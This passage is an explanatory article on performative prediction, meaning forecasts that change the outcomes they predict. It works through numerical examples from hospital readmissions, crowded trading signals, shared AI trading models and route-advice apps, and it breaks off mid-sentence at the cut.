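# Conservative forecasts under adoption: when a forecaster with worse historical accuracy is safer in use

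## Historical accuracy, accuracy in use, and what a conservative forecast is

A forecast that people act on can change the outcome it predicts. Hospitals, for example, use statistical models to estimate how likely a patient is to return soon after discharge. When the estimate is high, staff arrange extra follow-up care, which prevents some of those patients from returning. An estimate that was right at discharge then turns out too high because staff acted on it.

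*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on such forecasts, discusses this case alongside one in which a model gives a patient a high chance of dying, the doctors replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies as a result. The model then looks correct in the records. Its estimate is a *self-fulfilling forecast*, meaning that it makes the outcome it predicts more likely. The readmission estimate is a *self-negating forecast* because it makes the predicted outcome less likely.

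Both cases are a problem for the usual way of choosing a forecaster, which is to run several candidates on past records and keep the one with the smallest error. Nobody was acting on the candidates' forecasts when those records were made. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting task as finding the model that is best on the data it brings about itself, even if it is not the best on the initial data. One option is a *conservative predictor*, a forecaster whose outputs stay closer to a cautious baseline, such as an average or "no change", than past data alone would justify. It is necessarily a little less accurate on past records, and whether its accuracy in use makes up for this depends on how people respond to its forecasts.

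### A hospital ward in numbers

Suppose 50% of the patients on a ward return within three months, but 70% of one frail group do. Nurses give follow-up visits in proportion to how far a patient's forecast is above 50%, and for every ten percentage points above it, the visits prevent five returns per 100 patients. A forecast of 70% for the frail group therefore lowers its return rate to 60%. A more cautious forecast of 60% leads to fewer visits, and 65% return.

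We score each forecast f by its squared error, counting a return as 1 and no return as 0. If the true rate is r, the expected squared error is r(1 − r) + (r − f)². The first term measures how unpredictable individual patients are, which no forecast for the group can change, and the second is the penalty for missing the rate.

*Historical risk* is a forecaster's expected loss on data from before its use. *Deployment risk*, called performative risk in machine learning, is its expected loss on the outcomes that arise when people act on its forecasts. The *feedback gap* is deployment risk minus historical risk. The figures for the frail group are as follows.

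| Forecast | Historical risk | Share who return once nurses act on it | Deployment risk | Feedback gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.220 | 0.550 | 0.310 | 0.090 |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.040 |
| 0.633 | 0.214 | 0.633 | 0.232 | 0.018 |
| 0.60 | 0.220 | 0.650 | 0.230 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0 |

The forecast of 0.70 is more accurate on past records, because the event occurred in 70 of 100 cases, but 0.60 is more accurate in use. A forecast can also be too conservative. A forecaster who gives the frail group the ward average of 0.50 triggers no extra visits and has no feedback gap, but has the same deployment risk as the forecaster who said 0.70.

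*Adoption* is the share of people, money or decisions that follow the forecast, and the ranking depends on it. The table assumes that every nurse uses the forecasts. If only some do and the rest carry on as before, the effect on returns falls in proportion, and 0.70 ranks above 0.60 until a third of the nurses use them.

To write the same set-up in symbols, let H be the signal, here the 20 points by which the frail group's past rate exceeds the baseline. The forecaster publishes a forecast cH above the baseline. The *shrinkage factor* c equals 1 for the best fit to past data, and smaller values are more conservative, so c = 0.5 turns a forecast of 0.70 into 0.60. The outcome, measured from the same baseline, is Y = H − gcH + noise, where the *feedback strength* g is how far acting on the forecast moves the outcome in the opposite direction. On the ward, g is 0.5 at full adoption. If g is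 negative, the outcome moves in the same direction as the forecast, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient with a poor prognosis.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the subject the framework that most later work uses. A model has parameters θ, the numbers that fix what it predicts for each case. Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed distribution of data and looks for the θ with the lowest expected loss on it. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a *distribution map* D(θ), the rule that gives the distribution of data arising when someone deploys model θ. Deployment risk is then the loss of θ on its own data:

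PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Z is a case, including its features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss. Because θ appears twice, adjusting the model to fit the data also changes the data.

The map covers both people whose outcomes change because of a forecast and people who change the features that go into one. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model of student success counts the books in the house. For simplicity, the framework assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, no matter when or how often someone deploys it, so the basic version leaves out habit and gradual loss of trust.

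In stochastic optimisation, the mathematics of choosing well when outcomes are random, a distribution that varies with the decision is called *decision-dependent*. For example, a shopkeeper faces uncertain demand, and the price she sets changes the probability of each level of demand. In performative prediction, the decision is the choice of θ. The term "decision-dependent" is older than "performative" and is broader, because it also covers decisions that are not forecasts, such as the shopkeeper's price.

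Under feedback, "best model" can mean two things. A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so an analyst who refits it on those data gets the same model back. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest deployment risk of all available models. On the ward, a forecast of 0.633 is stable because 63.3% of the frail patients return when the nurses respond to it. The optimal forecast is 0.60, even though 65% of the patients return under it and the analyst would want to raise it.

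The forecast that is five points too low has the smaller error because individual outcomes are slightly easier to predict when 65% of patients return than when 63.3% do. This lowers the squared error by about 0.0047, more than the 0.0025 added by the miss.

The ward is the X = +1 case of a coin example from Perdomo and colleagues. Their coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where the feature X is +1 or −1, μ is the coin's bias without feedback, ε is the strength of the performative effect, and the forecast is ½ + θX. The best fit without feedback is θ = μ. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). When ε is positive, outcomes move toward the forecast, and both models are bolder than the historical fit. The formulas also hold for negative ε. With μ = 0.2 and ε = −½, they give θ = 0.133 and θ = 0.1, and adding ½ gives the ward's 0.633 and 0.60.

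In the coin example, the feedback gap works out to −2εθ². When outcomes move against the forecast, the gap is a penalty that grows with the square of the forecast's boldness, so halving the boldness removes three quarters of it. When outcomes move with the forecast, the gap changes sign, and a bold forecaster does better in use than on past data.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe testing for stability by collecting data under current conditions, fitting the best model to them, and checking whether that model beats the one in use. Under suitable conditions, repeated retraining leads to a stable model. They compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never provide evidence against it. Certifying that a model is optimal would require knowing how people would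 respond to models that nobody has deployed.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also split deployment risk into the loss under current conditions and the change in loss that deployment causes. If the current conditions are those from before anyone used the model, the two parts are historical risk and the feedback gap. A forecaster can therefore get a low error by describing the world better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, or by changing the outcome, which they call *steering*.

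Steering makes a low error hard to interpret. Suppose that in another ward 30 in 100 patients return, and that the visits prompted by a forecast of 0.30 reduce this to 20. The forecast is now ten percentage points too high, but its mean squared error drops from 0.21 to 0.17 because the patients' outcomes vary less. An auditor who looked only at the error would conclude that the model had improved.

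Requiring forecasts to match outcomes doesn't help either. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among the cases with a forecast of 70%, the event happens 70% of the time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasts can satisfy a demanding version of this condition, be performatively stable, and still have the highest deployment risk of any model in the comparison. To see how this can happen, suppose an event happens with exactly the probability that a trusted forecaster announces. Announcements of 50% and 100% are then both perfectly calibrated, but the first has an expected squared error of 0.25, the highest possible in this case, and the second has no error.

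### Whether a public forecast can come true

Economists long argued over a more basic question, whether a public forecast about society can be right at all. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the doubt to a 1928 thesis by Oskar Morgenstern. He held that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome and so invalidated the forecast. In one of his examples, Sherlock Holmes flees Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride through to Dover, Holmes should get off early, but if Moriarty foresees that, Holmes should stay on, and the reasoning continues without end.

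Morgenstern was still almost as critical a decade later. In *The Limits of Economics* (1937), he wrote that the future depends in part on what individuals expect of it, and that their expectations depend on one another. He called detailed "economic prognosis" the most serious misuse of business-cycle research. But in that passage he objected mostly to statistics without theory, and he exempted the conditional predictions made by applying a theorem to a concrete case.

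Two replies came out in 1954, *The Predictability of Social Events* by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) and a paper by Herbert Simon about election polls. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which nobody else hears and which therefore changes nothing, from a public one. They asked whether a public prediction could come true despite its effects. They and Simon both concluded that it could, provided the outcome responds to the prediction without jumps.

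In one dimension the argument needs only a square and a diagonal. Let the outcome lie between 0 and 1, and let R(x) be the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes x. A forecast comes true wherever the curve R(x) meets the diagonal, where R(x) = x. At x = 0 the curve can't be below the diagonal, and at x = 1 it can't be above it, because the outcome never leaves the range from 0 to 1. An unbroken curve that starts on or above a line and ends on or below it has to meet the line somewhere. (For several quantities at once, the same conclusion needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.)

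For forecasts of 0.50 or more, the ward's curve is R(x) = 0.95 − 0.5x, which crosses the diagonal at the stable forecast, 0.633. The correct public forecast on the ward is therefore conservative, since it lies between the ward average and the 70% that would have been correct if the hospital had kept the forecast private.

The condition about jumps can fail in practice, because people often act on thresholds. Suppose the nurses visit exactly those frail patients whose forecast is 0.65 or more, and that the visits cut the rate from 0.70 to 0.50. Every forecast below 0.65 then leads to a rate of 0.70, and every forecast of 0.65 or more leads to 0.50, so no single forecast matches the resulting rate. Perdomo solves this by letting the forecaster randomise. If three forecasts in four are just below 0.65 and the fourth is exactly 0.65, the return rate averages 65%, and forecast and outcome agree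 on average. His theorem does not require continuity, and he shows how to find such forecasts efficiently from data.

Finding them was the weak spot of the 1954 argument. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster has to know R, including how far the public will believe the announcement, and that the correct forecast is different for every degree of belief. He relaxes this requirement by sorting people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do (as in traffic jams), and "trackers", who do the same as others (as in bank runs). He finds that with a substantial share of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. Among trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even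 when no correct private one was available.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. The 1954 replies refute the claim that public forecasts must always fail, but a forecaster still can't assume that a correct one exists.

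### Noise and selection

Feedback is only one reason to pull a forecast back, and people easily confuse it with two others.

One is noise in small samples. Suppose the figure of 70% came from just 20 frail patients, 14 of whom returned. Part of the excess over the ward's 50% is probably luck. A statistician who counts the ward average as 20 more patients, 10 of whom returned, would forecast (14 + 10)/40, or 0.60. This forecast also has the lowest deployment risk in the table, but that is a coincidence. The statistician shrinks the estimate because the sample is small, and that reason disappears as data accumulate. With 1,400 returns among 2,000 patients, the same rule gives 0.698. Past data justify this kind of shrinking, so it does not by itself make a forecaster conservative in the sense defined above.

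The other is selection. If ten follow-up programmes each truly cut returns by ten points, and an unbiased trial of each measures the cut with a standard error of five points, the best-looking programme will on average show a cut of nearly 18 points. This is because the hospital picks the programme with the largest measurement error in its favour. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The remedy is to shrink the estimate for the chosen programme or to measure its effect again.

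More data from before adoption will expose both problems, but not feedback. A million such records would still give 70% for the frail group, and the forecast of 0.70 would still fail in use. Learning g requires observing what people do when they have the forecast. The corrections also compound, and one can't replace another. On a ward with 20 frail patients on record and nurses who respond as described, the forecaster should first cut the signal from 20 points to 10 because of noise and then halve it again because of feedback, which gives a forecast of 0.55.

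### What "safer" can mean

The claim that a conservative forecast is safer has at least three readings, and on the ward they recommend different numbers.

If safer means *lower error in use*, which is what deployment risk measures, the choice is 0.60. This meaning suits a forecaster whose users mainly need to rely on the figure, for instance to plan next month's beds.

If it means *less harm to outcomes*, caution is the wrong direction on this ward. Lowering the forecast from 0.70 to 0.60 reduces the error but leads to five more returns per hundred frail patients. A wildly exaggerated forecast of 0.80 would lead to the fewest returns in the table, 55 per hundred, though it would take up nurses' time that the table leaves out. Where the forecast leads doctors to withdraw treatment, the direction reverses and a cautious forecast protects the patient. Whether caution reduces harm therefore depends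 on whether the action that the forecast triggers is a good one. As Perdomo notes, the formal framework can accommodate the aim of reducing harm, because the loss doesn't have to measure accuracy and can reward the desired outcome instead.

Fybish and Susnjak report a dispute about whether forecasters should pursue that aim. The *appraisal view* treats a forecast's influence as potentially good, and the *mitigation view* calls for counteracting it. Khosrowi, who drew the distinction, finds neither satisfactory. A model may lose credibility if its makers shape it by their values, and removing its influence may sacrifice real benefits. The exaggerated 0.80 illustrates the first worry, since it would influence the nurses only until they looked at the records.

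The remaining reading is *fidelity to the untouched population*, meaning the outcomes that would occur if nobody acted on any forecast. By this standard the right number is 0.70, the unshrunk historical fit, and every conservative forecast is a distortion. A nurse deciding whom to visit arguably needs this number most, because she wants to know how the patient would fare without her. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) formally defines such a baseline predictor as the expected outcome for a patient with given features when the support system is switched off. This predictor does not minimise deployment risk, but it is performatively stable in one setting the paper analyses, provided that each round of retraining re-estimates the switched-off outcome and corrects for the system's own influence. An analyst on the ward who skipped the correction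 would see 60% of the frail patients return and revise the forecast to 0.60. The nurses would then visit these patients less often, although their underlying risk had not changed.

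## A trading signal that more and more investors follow

Suppose a fund finds a signal in past data that predicts which shares will rise over the next month. While few investors know of it, their trades hardly move prices, and the signal works about as well as it did in the past data. Once many investors follow it, their orders for the same shares push the price up before most of them have bought. If a share would have gained 2% over the month and the early buying takes up 1%, the followers can expect only the other 1%, so the 2% forecast is too high because people acted on it.

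In *Algometrics*, Schmitt (2026) studies this case theoretically, for markets where algorithms forecast prices and trade on the forecasts. One theorem gives the exact point at which the forecaster with the lower error on past data starts to have the higher error in use.

### The theorem step by step

The signal H is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. If nobody trades on it, the return that follows is Y = H + noise, where the noise is independent of H and has mean 0 and variance σ². The forecaster publishes cH, with a shrinkage factor c between 0 and 1. Investors trade in proportion to the published forecast, so their total order is αcH, where α is adoption. Each unit of that order moves the return against the forecast by γ, the price impact. In use, the return is therefore

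Y = H − γαcH + noise.

The feedback strength g is the product γα. A thinly traded market, where small orders move prices a lot, has a high γ, and a popular signal has a high α. So g grows as more investors follow the signal, even if nothing else changes.

On past data the forecast error is cH − (H + noise), or (c − 1)H − noise. To get the expected squared error, we square this and average. The cross term drops out because the noise is independent of H, and H² averages 1, which leaves

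historical risk = (c − 1)² + σ².

In use the error is cH − (H − gcH + noise), or (c(1 + g) − 1)H − noise. The same step gives

deployment risk = (c(1 + g) − 1)² + σ².

No forecaster can get rid of σ², so the comparison depends only on the excess above it. For the unshrunk forecaster, c = 1, the excess is zero on past data and g² in use. A conservative forecaster with factor c' therefore has the lower deployment risk when g² is greater than (c'(1 + g) − 1)². If c'(1 + g) is at most 1, the cautious forecast is still no bolder than the outcome it leads to. Taking square roots then gives g > 1 − c'(1 + g), which rearranges to

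g > (1 − c')/(1 + c').

If c'(1 + g) is above 1, both forecasts overshoot, the unshrunk one by more, and the cautious forecaster wins without any further condition.

Schmitt illustrates this with c' = 0.25 and γ = 1.35. The threshold is then g = 0.6, which the market reaches when about 44% of the capital follows the signal.

| Adoption α | Feedback strength g | Excess deployment risk, c = 1 | Excess deployment risk, c = 0.25 | Factor with the lowest deployment risk |
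|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 22% | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 44% | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 1.35 | 1.82 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

The cautious forecaster's error falls as adoption rises. This is steering, because the followers' trades have pulled returns down towards a forecast that used to be too low.

The last column comes from setting the excess to zero, which happens when c(1 + g) = 1, so the best factor is

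c = 1/(1 + g).

This formula follows directly from the expression for deployment risk, though Schmitt does not state it. On the hospital ward, where g was 0.5, it gives c = 2/3 and therefore the forecast of 0.633, which was performatively stable but not optimal. In Schmitt's market, the factor given by the formula is both performatively stable and optimal because there, unlike on the ward, the noise has the same variance whatever the forecaster publishes.

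Shrinking too far also increases error in use. At 22% adoption, the forecaster with c = 0.25 has five times the excess error of the one who did not shrink at all. A factor below 1 beats c = 1 in use if it is above (1 − g)/(1 + g), which is 0.54 at g = 0.3. Every smaller factor beats c = 1 only when g exceeds 1, and this includes c = 0, a forecaster who always predicts an average return. On past data, the best factor adds an extra error of (g/(1 + g))², which is 0.05, 0.14 and 0.33 for the three positive values of g in the table. A fund that chose by historical error alone would therefore reject the best factor in all three cases.

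The reversal would be harder to notice in real markets than in Schmitt's example. The example sets σ at 0.5, so the signal accounts for 80% of the variance of returns before anyone trades on it. Real returns are much noisier, and Schmitt describes markets as only weakly predictable. If the signal accounted for 1% of the variance instead, the two deployment risks at full adoption would be 100.8 and 99.2. The ranking would be the same, but a fund would need a long record to notice it.

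### Who follows, and in which direction

The theorem scores each forecaster on the returns that its own followers bring about. Schmitt stresses that it therefore compares two policies, each with its own market, rather than two forecasts of the same returns. The distinction matters for a small fund in a market where everyone else follows the unshrunk signal. The others' trades leave a return of (1 − g)H plus noise, which the small fund cannot change, so its best factor is 1 − g. At g = 0.6 it should forecast 0.4H, whereas a forecaster that everyone follows should publish 0.63H. At g = 1.35 its best factor is negative, so it should bet against the crowd.

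Schmitt considers only feedback that works against the forecast. The formula for the best factor also covers a negative g, and then it calls for a factor above 1. In a market, the sign can depend on when the followers buy. Take again the share that would have gained 2% over the month. If the followers buy on the first morning and lift the price by 1%, then 1% remains for the rest of the month, and g is 0.5. If they spread the same purchases over the month, their buying adds to the rise that the forecaster is trying to predict, which becomes 3%, and g is −0.5. The best factor is now 2. A forecast of 4% would attract twice the buying, add 2% to the original 2%, and come true. A forecaster who shrank out of general caution would be wrong in both periods, before adoption and after it. (At g = −1 the formula breaks down, because the outcome runs ahead of the forecast as fast as the forecaster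 raises it.)

### Low error and high profit

Investors want returns, and a small forecast error is only a means to them. Schmitt's paper does not calculate trading profit, but its equations are enough to do so. The followers hold a position of αcH and earn the return Y on it. Multiplying the two and averaging gives

expected profit = αc(1 − gc).

The factor c appears twice because a bolder forecast means a larger position, and the larger position reduces the return. For positive g, profit is highest at c = 1/(2g) and error is lowest at c = 1/(1 + g). These values are equal only when g = 1. The next table divides profit by α to show the profit per unit of following capital.

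| g | Profit, c = 1 | Profit, c = 0.25 | Profit at the factor with least error | Highest profit, and its factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.83, at c = 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.42, at c = 0.83 |
| 1.35 | −0.35 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19, at c = 0.37 |

At g = 0.6 the two forecasters have the same error, but the unshrunk one earns its followers nearly twice as much. The cautious forecaster becomes more profitable only when g exceeds 1/(1 + c'), which is 0.8 here. Investors therefore do better with a forecast bolder than the most accurate one when feedback is weak, and with a more cautious one when it is strong. Below g = 0.5, they do better with an exaggerated forecast. The calculation leaves out trading costs and risk, both of which favour smaller positions.

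The problem arises partly because the model ties the position to the forecast. A fund can separate them by keeping its most accurate forecast and taking only a fraction of the position it implies. But no single fund has a reason to hold back as much as the group should, because each new order lowers everyone's return and the fund that places it bears only part of the loss. If n equal funds each choose their most profitable order given the others' orders, together they trade 2n/(n + 1) times the amount that would maximise their combined profit. With ten funds, that is about 1.8 times, and their combined profit is about a third of what one fund would have made alone.

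### What the theorem leaves out

This analysis covers a single period. Schmitt draws the signals from the market as it was before deployment and lets followers act only once, so none can leave after losses and no forecaster learns from the altered prices. The model also assumes that price impact is linear in order size, whereas studies of actual trades find, as Schmitt acknowledges, that it grows roughly with the square root of order size. An order four times as large then moves the price only about twice as far, so extrapolating linearly from γ measured on small trades would overstate g at high adoption.

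The paper also contains no data on any real asset. The value of 1.35 for γ is an illustration, and records from before anyone traded on the forecast could not have been used to find a better one. Without an estimate, Schmitt can still show that the feedback gap is no larger than the product of how sensitive returns are to orders, how large the orders are, and how fast the loss changes with the return. A simple rule that half the market follows may therefore be less safe to judge on its history than a very complicated model that controls little money.

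### Returns after publication

Publication in an academic journal provides a rough test because it makes a signal available to many more investors at a known date. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examines 97 characteristics, such as a company's size or its recent share price growth, that 80 published studies had linked to later returns. For each characteristic, the paper simulates a portfolio that buys the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and sells short the fifth with the lowest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price drops. The paper then compares returns during the original study's sample period, between the end of that sample and publication, and after publication, up to 2013.

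The average portfolio earned 0.582% a month in the original samples, 0.402% between the end of those samples and publication, and 0.264% after publication. In a regression that compares each portfolio with its own past, returns were 26% below their original-sample level in the second period and 58% below it in the third.

The middle period lasted almost five years on average. Its data were new, but most investors had not yet seen the study, so a signal that had looked good by luck would already perform worse, even without feedback. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that luck and selection can account for, since some investors will have read early drafts and begun to trade. They attribute the remaining 32 points to investors who learned of the signal from the publication.

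Other changes in the market fit this explanation. After a signal was published, trading volume in the affected shares rose, and short sellers concentrated more on the shares it marked as overpriced. Returns after publication were lower for portfolios of shares that are cheap and safe to trade, which one would expect to attract more money. A published portfolio's returns moved more closely with those of other published portfolios and less closely with those of portfolios based on signals not yet published, as if the same investors now held all the published ones.

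McLean and Pontiff still found a decline of 53% after publication when they compared each portfolio with the average portfolio in the same month. This comparison allows for the possibility that signals of every kind were fading anyway, as trading became cheaper and hedge funds multiplied. The signals with the highest original returns lost the most, perhaps because investors went for the most attractive ones, but the optimizer's curse would produce the same pattern.

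Not every signal faded. McLean and Pontiff mention an earlier finding that momentum, the strategy of buying recent winners, earned higher returns after a well-known 1993 paper described it. They also considered whether money flowing into slow-changing signals might temporarily support their returns, which in Schmitt's terms would be a negative g. Such signals faded somewhat less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

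McLean and Pontiff do not estimate g, but a crude estimate can be made from their figures. In their regression, the average return drops from 0.432% in the middle period to 0.245% after publication, a loss of 43%. If followers' trades caused all of that loss, and they traded on the unshrunk signal, then 1 − g is 0.57 and g is 0.43. The best shrinkage factor would then be 0.70. Any factor between 0.40 and 1 would beat the unshrunk forecast in use, but Schmitt's 0.25 would do worse than no shrinking. If something other than trading caused part of the loss, g is smaller and the forecast should be shrunk less.

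In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) rebuilt 72 published strategies from American data for 1963 to 2014 and measured each strategy's Sharpe ratio, its average return divided by its volatility. Among the 60 strategies that had worked reasonably well in their original samples, the ratio dropped by 43% on average after publication. Falck and colleagues then examined which features of a strategy, measurable in advance, predicted how much its ratio would drop.

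The year of publication alone accounted for about 30% of the variation, and each later year added five percentage points to the loss. Signs of overfitting, or tuning a strategy to accidents of the sample, accounted for another 15%. These signs included a formula with many operations and a result that depended on a few extreme returns. Measures of how easily investors could trade a strategy explained almost none of the remaining variation.

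This weakens the case for feedback but doesn't settle it. The publication year fits both explanations, since researchers may have searched the data more desperately to find newer strategies, and those strategies may also attract money faster. The trading measures cover how long a strategy holds its shares and how large and liquid those shares are, but not how much money followed the strategy, which is what α stands for. Falck and colleagues concede that better measures could change how the two explanations compare.

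They point to timing as further evidence. On average, performance weakened about a year and a half before publication, when drafts were circulating, and so abruptly that they doubt new money could have come in fast enough to cause the drop. McLean and Pontiff found a slower decline, with returns holding steady for the first two years after publication and falling further in the third and fourth, although they warn that estimates for single years are imprecise.

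Which explanation is right matters to a forecaster because only the part of the decline that followers cause is a reason to shrink a forecast more than past data justify.

### August 2007

Schmitt cites the August 2007 losses of quantitative hedge funds as the standard example of funds failing together because they used similar signals. From 6 to 9 August, some of the most successful of these funds reported record losses. Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, quote press reports of a Highbridge fund that was down 18% by 8 August and a Goldman Sachs fund that lost more than 30% in a week. The funds held as many shares short as they owned to protect themselves from market-wide swings, and the wider share market had been fairly calm.

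Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions, so they simulated five portfolios based on widely known signals. Three bought shares that were cheap relative to the company's book value, earnings or cash flow, and two bought shares whose price or earnings had been growing. Each portfolio held the top tenth of the companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies, and sold the bottom tenth short.

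They also tested how well the five signals explained differences in trading between shares each day. If funds were closing similar portfolios, trading should have concentrated in the shares that the signals rated highest or lowest. The signals had never explained more than 5% of the differences before July 2007, but they explained over 10% in early August. Funds seemed to be unwinding the portfolios based on cheapness on 2 and 3 August, and the portfolios based on growth fell sharply on the 8th and 9th. On Friday 10 August all five portfolios rebounded, making up nearly all of the previous four days' losses.

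Khandani and Lo infer from this that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to meet demands from lenders after losses in an unrelated market. Its sales moved prices against every fund with a similar portfolio. Those funds then sold too, because their own rules or their lenders required it. From 8 August, traders who normally buy what others are selling withdrew their money, which made matters worse. Khandani and Lo call this account speculative and the evidence for it indirect.

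Even if they are right, this mechanism differs from the one in the theorem. Schmitt's followers use up a signal by trading on it, which makes its forecasts too high. In August 2007 the losses came from followers closing their positions, and the rebound on the 10th suggests that the signals still worked. Borrowing ruined some funds. Khandani and Lo calculate that a manager who held eight dollars of the book-value portfolio for each dollar of capital would have lost 24% between the morning of 1 August and the close on the 7th. The manager would probably have had to cut the position by then and so missed much of the recovery. With half the position, the loss would have been 12%, and the manager might have been able to wait for the recovery. The episode is therefore a good argument for conservative positions in a crowded strategy, but a weak one for conservative forecasts.

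### When traders share the same models

In Schmitt's market the followers' trades make the forecast wrong. Followers' trades can also make an accurate forecast less valuable, because the price comes to reflect the information behind it. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, examined this with simulated markets in which neural networks learned to forecast an asset's payoff from public records. Each investor also had a private clue about the payoff, and their combined orders set the price. Within a group that made up 55% of the market, Shimao varied how many investors used a larger, more capable network.

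As adoption rose, the benefit of switching from the small network to the large one fell by 44%, from 0.0213 to 0.0119 in the model's monetary units. Shimao measured how much seeing the current price improved a forecast of the payoff. For an observer with a small model, this improvement grew by 12.4% as adoption rose, because the price reflected analysis that such an observer could not do. For an observer with an advanced model, it shrank by 6.8%, because investors with good forecasts from public data rely less on their private clues, so less of what only they know reaches the price.

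These results come from three training runs and six rounds of retraining. When Shimao kept supplying fresh training data, the networks' behaviour kept drifting, so the figures describe the market at one stage and may not describe where it ends up. Data on real companies support one part of the account. In quarterly earnings forecasts for 58,807 company-quarters, adding current market information cut the error of a simple model by 0.60% and that of a richer model by 0.14%. Adoption did not change in that comparison, so it cannot show what wider use of the richer model would do.

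Wider use can also make prices less accurate for everyone. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, work out when this happens in a simple market. Some investors value an asset with the help of AI models, others value it in their own way, and all of them make errors. Let K be the strength of the demand that comes from the models, and λ the strength with which the other investors respond to price. The expected squared gap between the price and the asset's true value is then

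(A + K²τ²)/(λ + K)²,

where A collects the errors of the other investors and the effect of random orders, and τ² is the variance of the models' combined error. As K grows from zero, the price at first improves, because it averages two sources of information. The error is smallest at K = A/(λτ²). Beyond that point the models' own mistakes get too much weight.

Li and Bandyopadhyay illustrate this with λ = 1 and A = 1. If all AI users rely on one model with an error variance of 0.5, the price error falls from 1 without the model to 0.33 at K = 2, then rises towards 0.5. If the users divide equally among three models with independent errors, each with a variance of 1, the lowest price error is 0.25, at K = 3. Each is less accurate than the single model, but their errors partly cancel. These numbers are not estimates from any market.

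In this benchmark too, users can reduce the error by changing their positions, without changing the model's valuations. At K = 10, the users of the single model have raised the price error to 0.42, and they would bring it back to its minimum by trading at a fifth of their current strength.

Counting the users of each model would not show how close a market is to that point. Li and Bandyopadhyay also ran simulated markets with 15 trading agents, five from each of three families of language models, and changed only the wording of company news. When they added explanations to an announcement of layoffs, one family's share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. Another family placed most of the orders when a share issue was announced in plainly factual terms. If orders were that concentrated in the three-model example, the price error would begin to rise at about K = 1.5 instead of 3, even with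 equal numbers of agents using each model. The simulated assets had no true value, so the experiments could not measure price error directly. But adoption in Schmitt's formula also depends on orders, so an estimate of g based on how many firms have a model could be far too high or too low.

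## Travel-time forecasts when many drivers use the same app

Drivers who follow the same route advice can crowd the faster road until it is no longer faster, much as investors who trade on the same signal can use up its profit. In an invented example, a thousand drivers commute by road A or road B, 500 on each. On either road the trip takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars, so it normally takes 30 minutes. One morning an accident adds 5 minutes to A. An app that reports present conditions shows 35 minutes for A and 30 for B, and a share m of A's drivers follow it and switch to B.

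When the 500m cars move from A to B, the trip on A gets 10m minutes shorter and the trip on B gets 10m minutes longer. Road A is then slower than B by 5 − 20m minutes, and the average trip across all thousand drivers takes (65 − 5m + 20m²)/2 minutes.

| Share of A's drivers who switch | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | 30 | 32.5 |
| 12.5% | 33.75 | 31.25 | 32.34 |
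| 25% | 32.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 50% | 30 | 35 | 33.75 |
| 100% | 25 | 40 | 40 |

The app's forecast that B is 5 minutes faster than A is exactly right if nobody acts on it. If all of A's drivers act on it, B becomes 15 minutes slower than A, so the forecast is off by 20 minutes and the average trip is 7.5 minutes longer than if nobody had acted on it. The most the average driver can save is about nine seconds, which happens when 12.5% of A's drivers act on the forecast.

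When a quarter of A's drivers switch to B, both roads take 32.5 minutes and nobody has a reason to change. The average is also back at 32.5 minutes, because drivers who started on A each save 2.5 minutes and those who started on B each lose 2.5. Advice can therefore be correct for everyone who follows it and still save no time overall.

### Forecasting the drivers' reaction

One remedy is to announce the gap that will remain after drivers react. Suppose everyone has the app, and a fifth of the drivers on the slower road switch for each minute of announced gap, so that all of them switch at 5 minutes. If the app shows A as slower by x minutes, the gap becomes 5 − 4x, which matches the announcement when x = 1. The feedback strength g is 4 here, so the formula c = 1/(1 + g) from the trading example gives the same result, a fifth of the original 5 minutes.

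A real network has too many roads and routes for simple algebra to produce a forecast that comes true, so the operator has to search for one. Kaysi (1992), in the MIT doctoral dissertation *Framework and Models for the Provision of Real-Time Driver Information*, proposed that a traffic control centre do this on a computer before advising drivers. The centre assumes some advice, simulates how drivers would respond, calculates the resulting travel times, and checks whether the advice still holds. If it doesn't, the centre revises the advice and tries again.

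The obvious revision is to use the simulated result as the next forecast, but on the two roads this fails:

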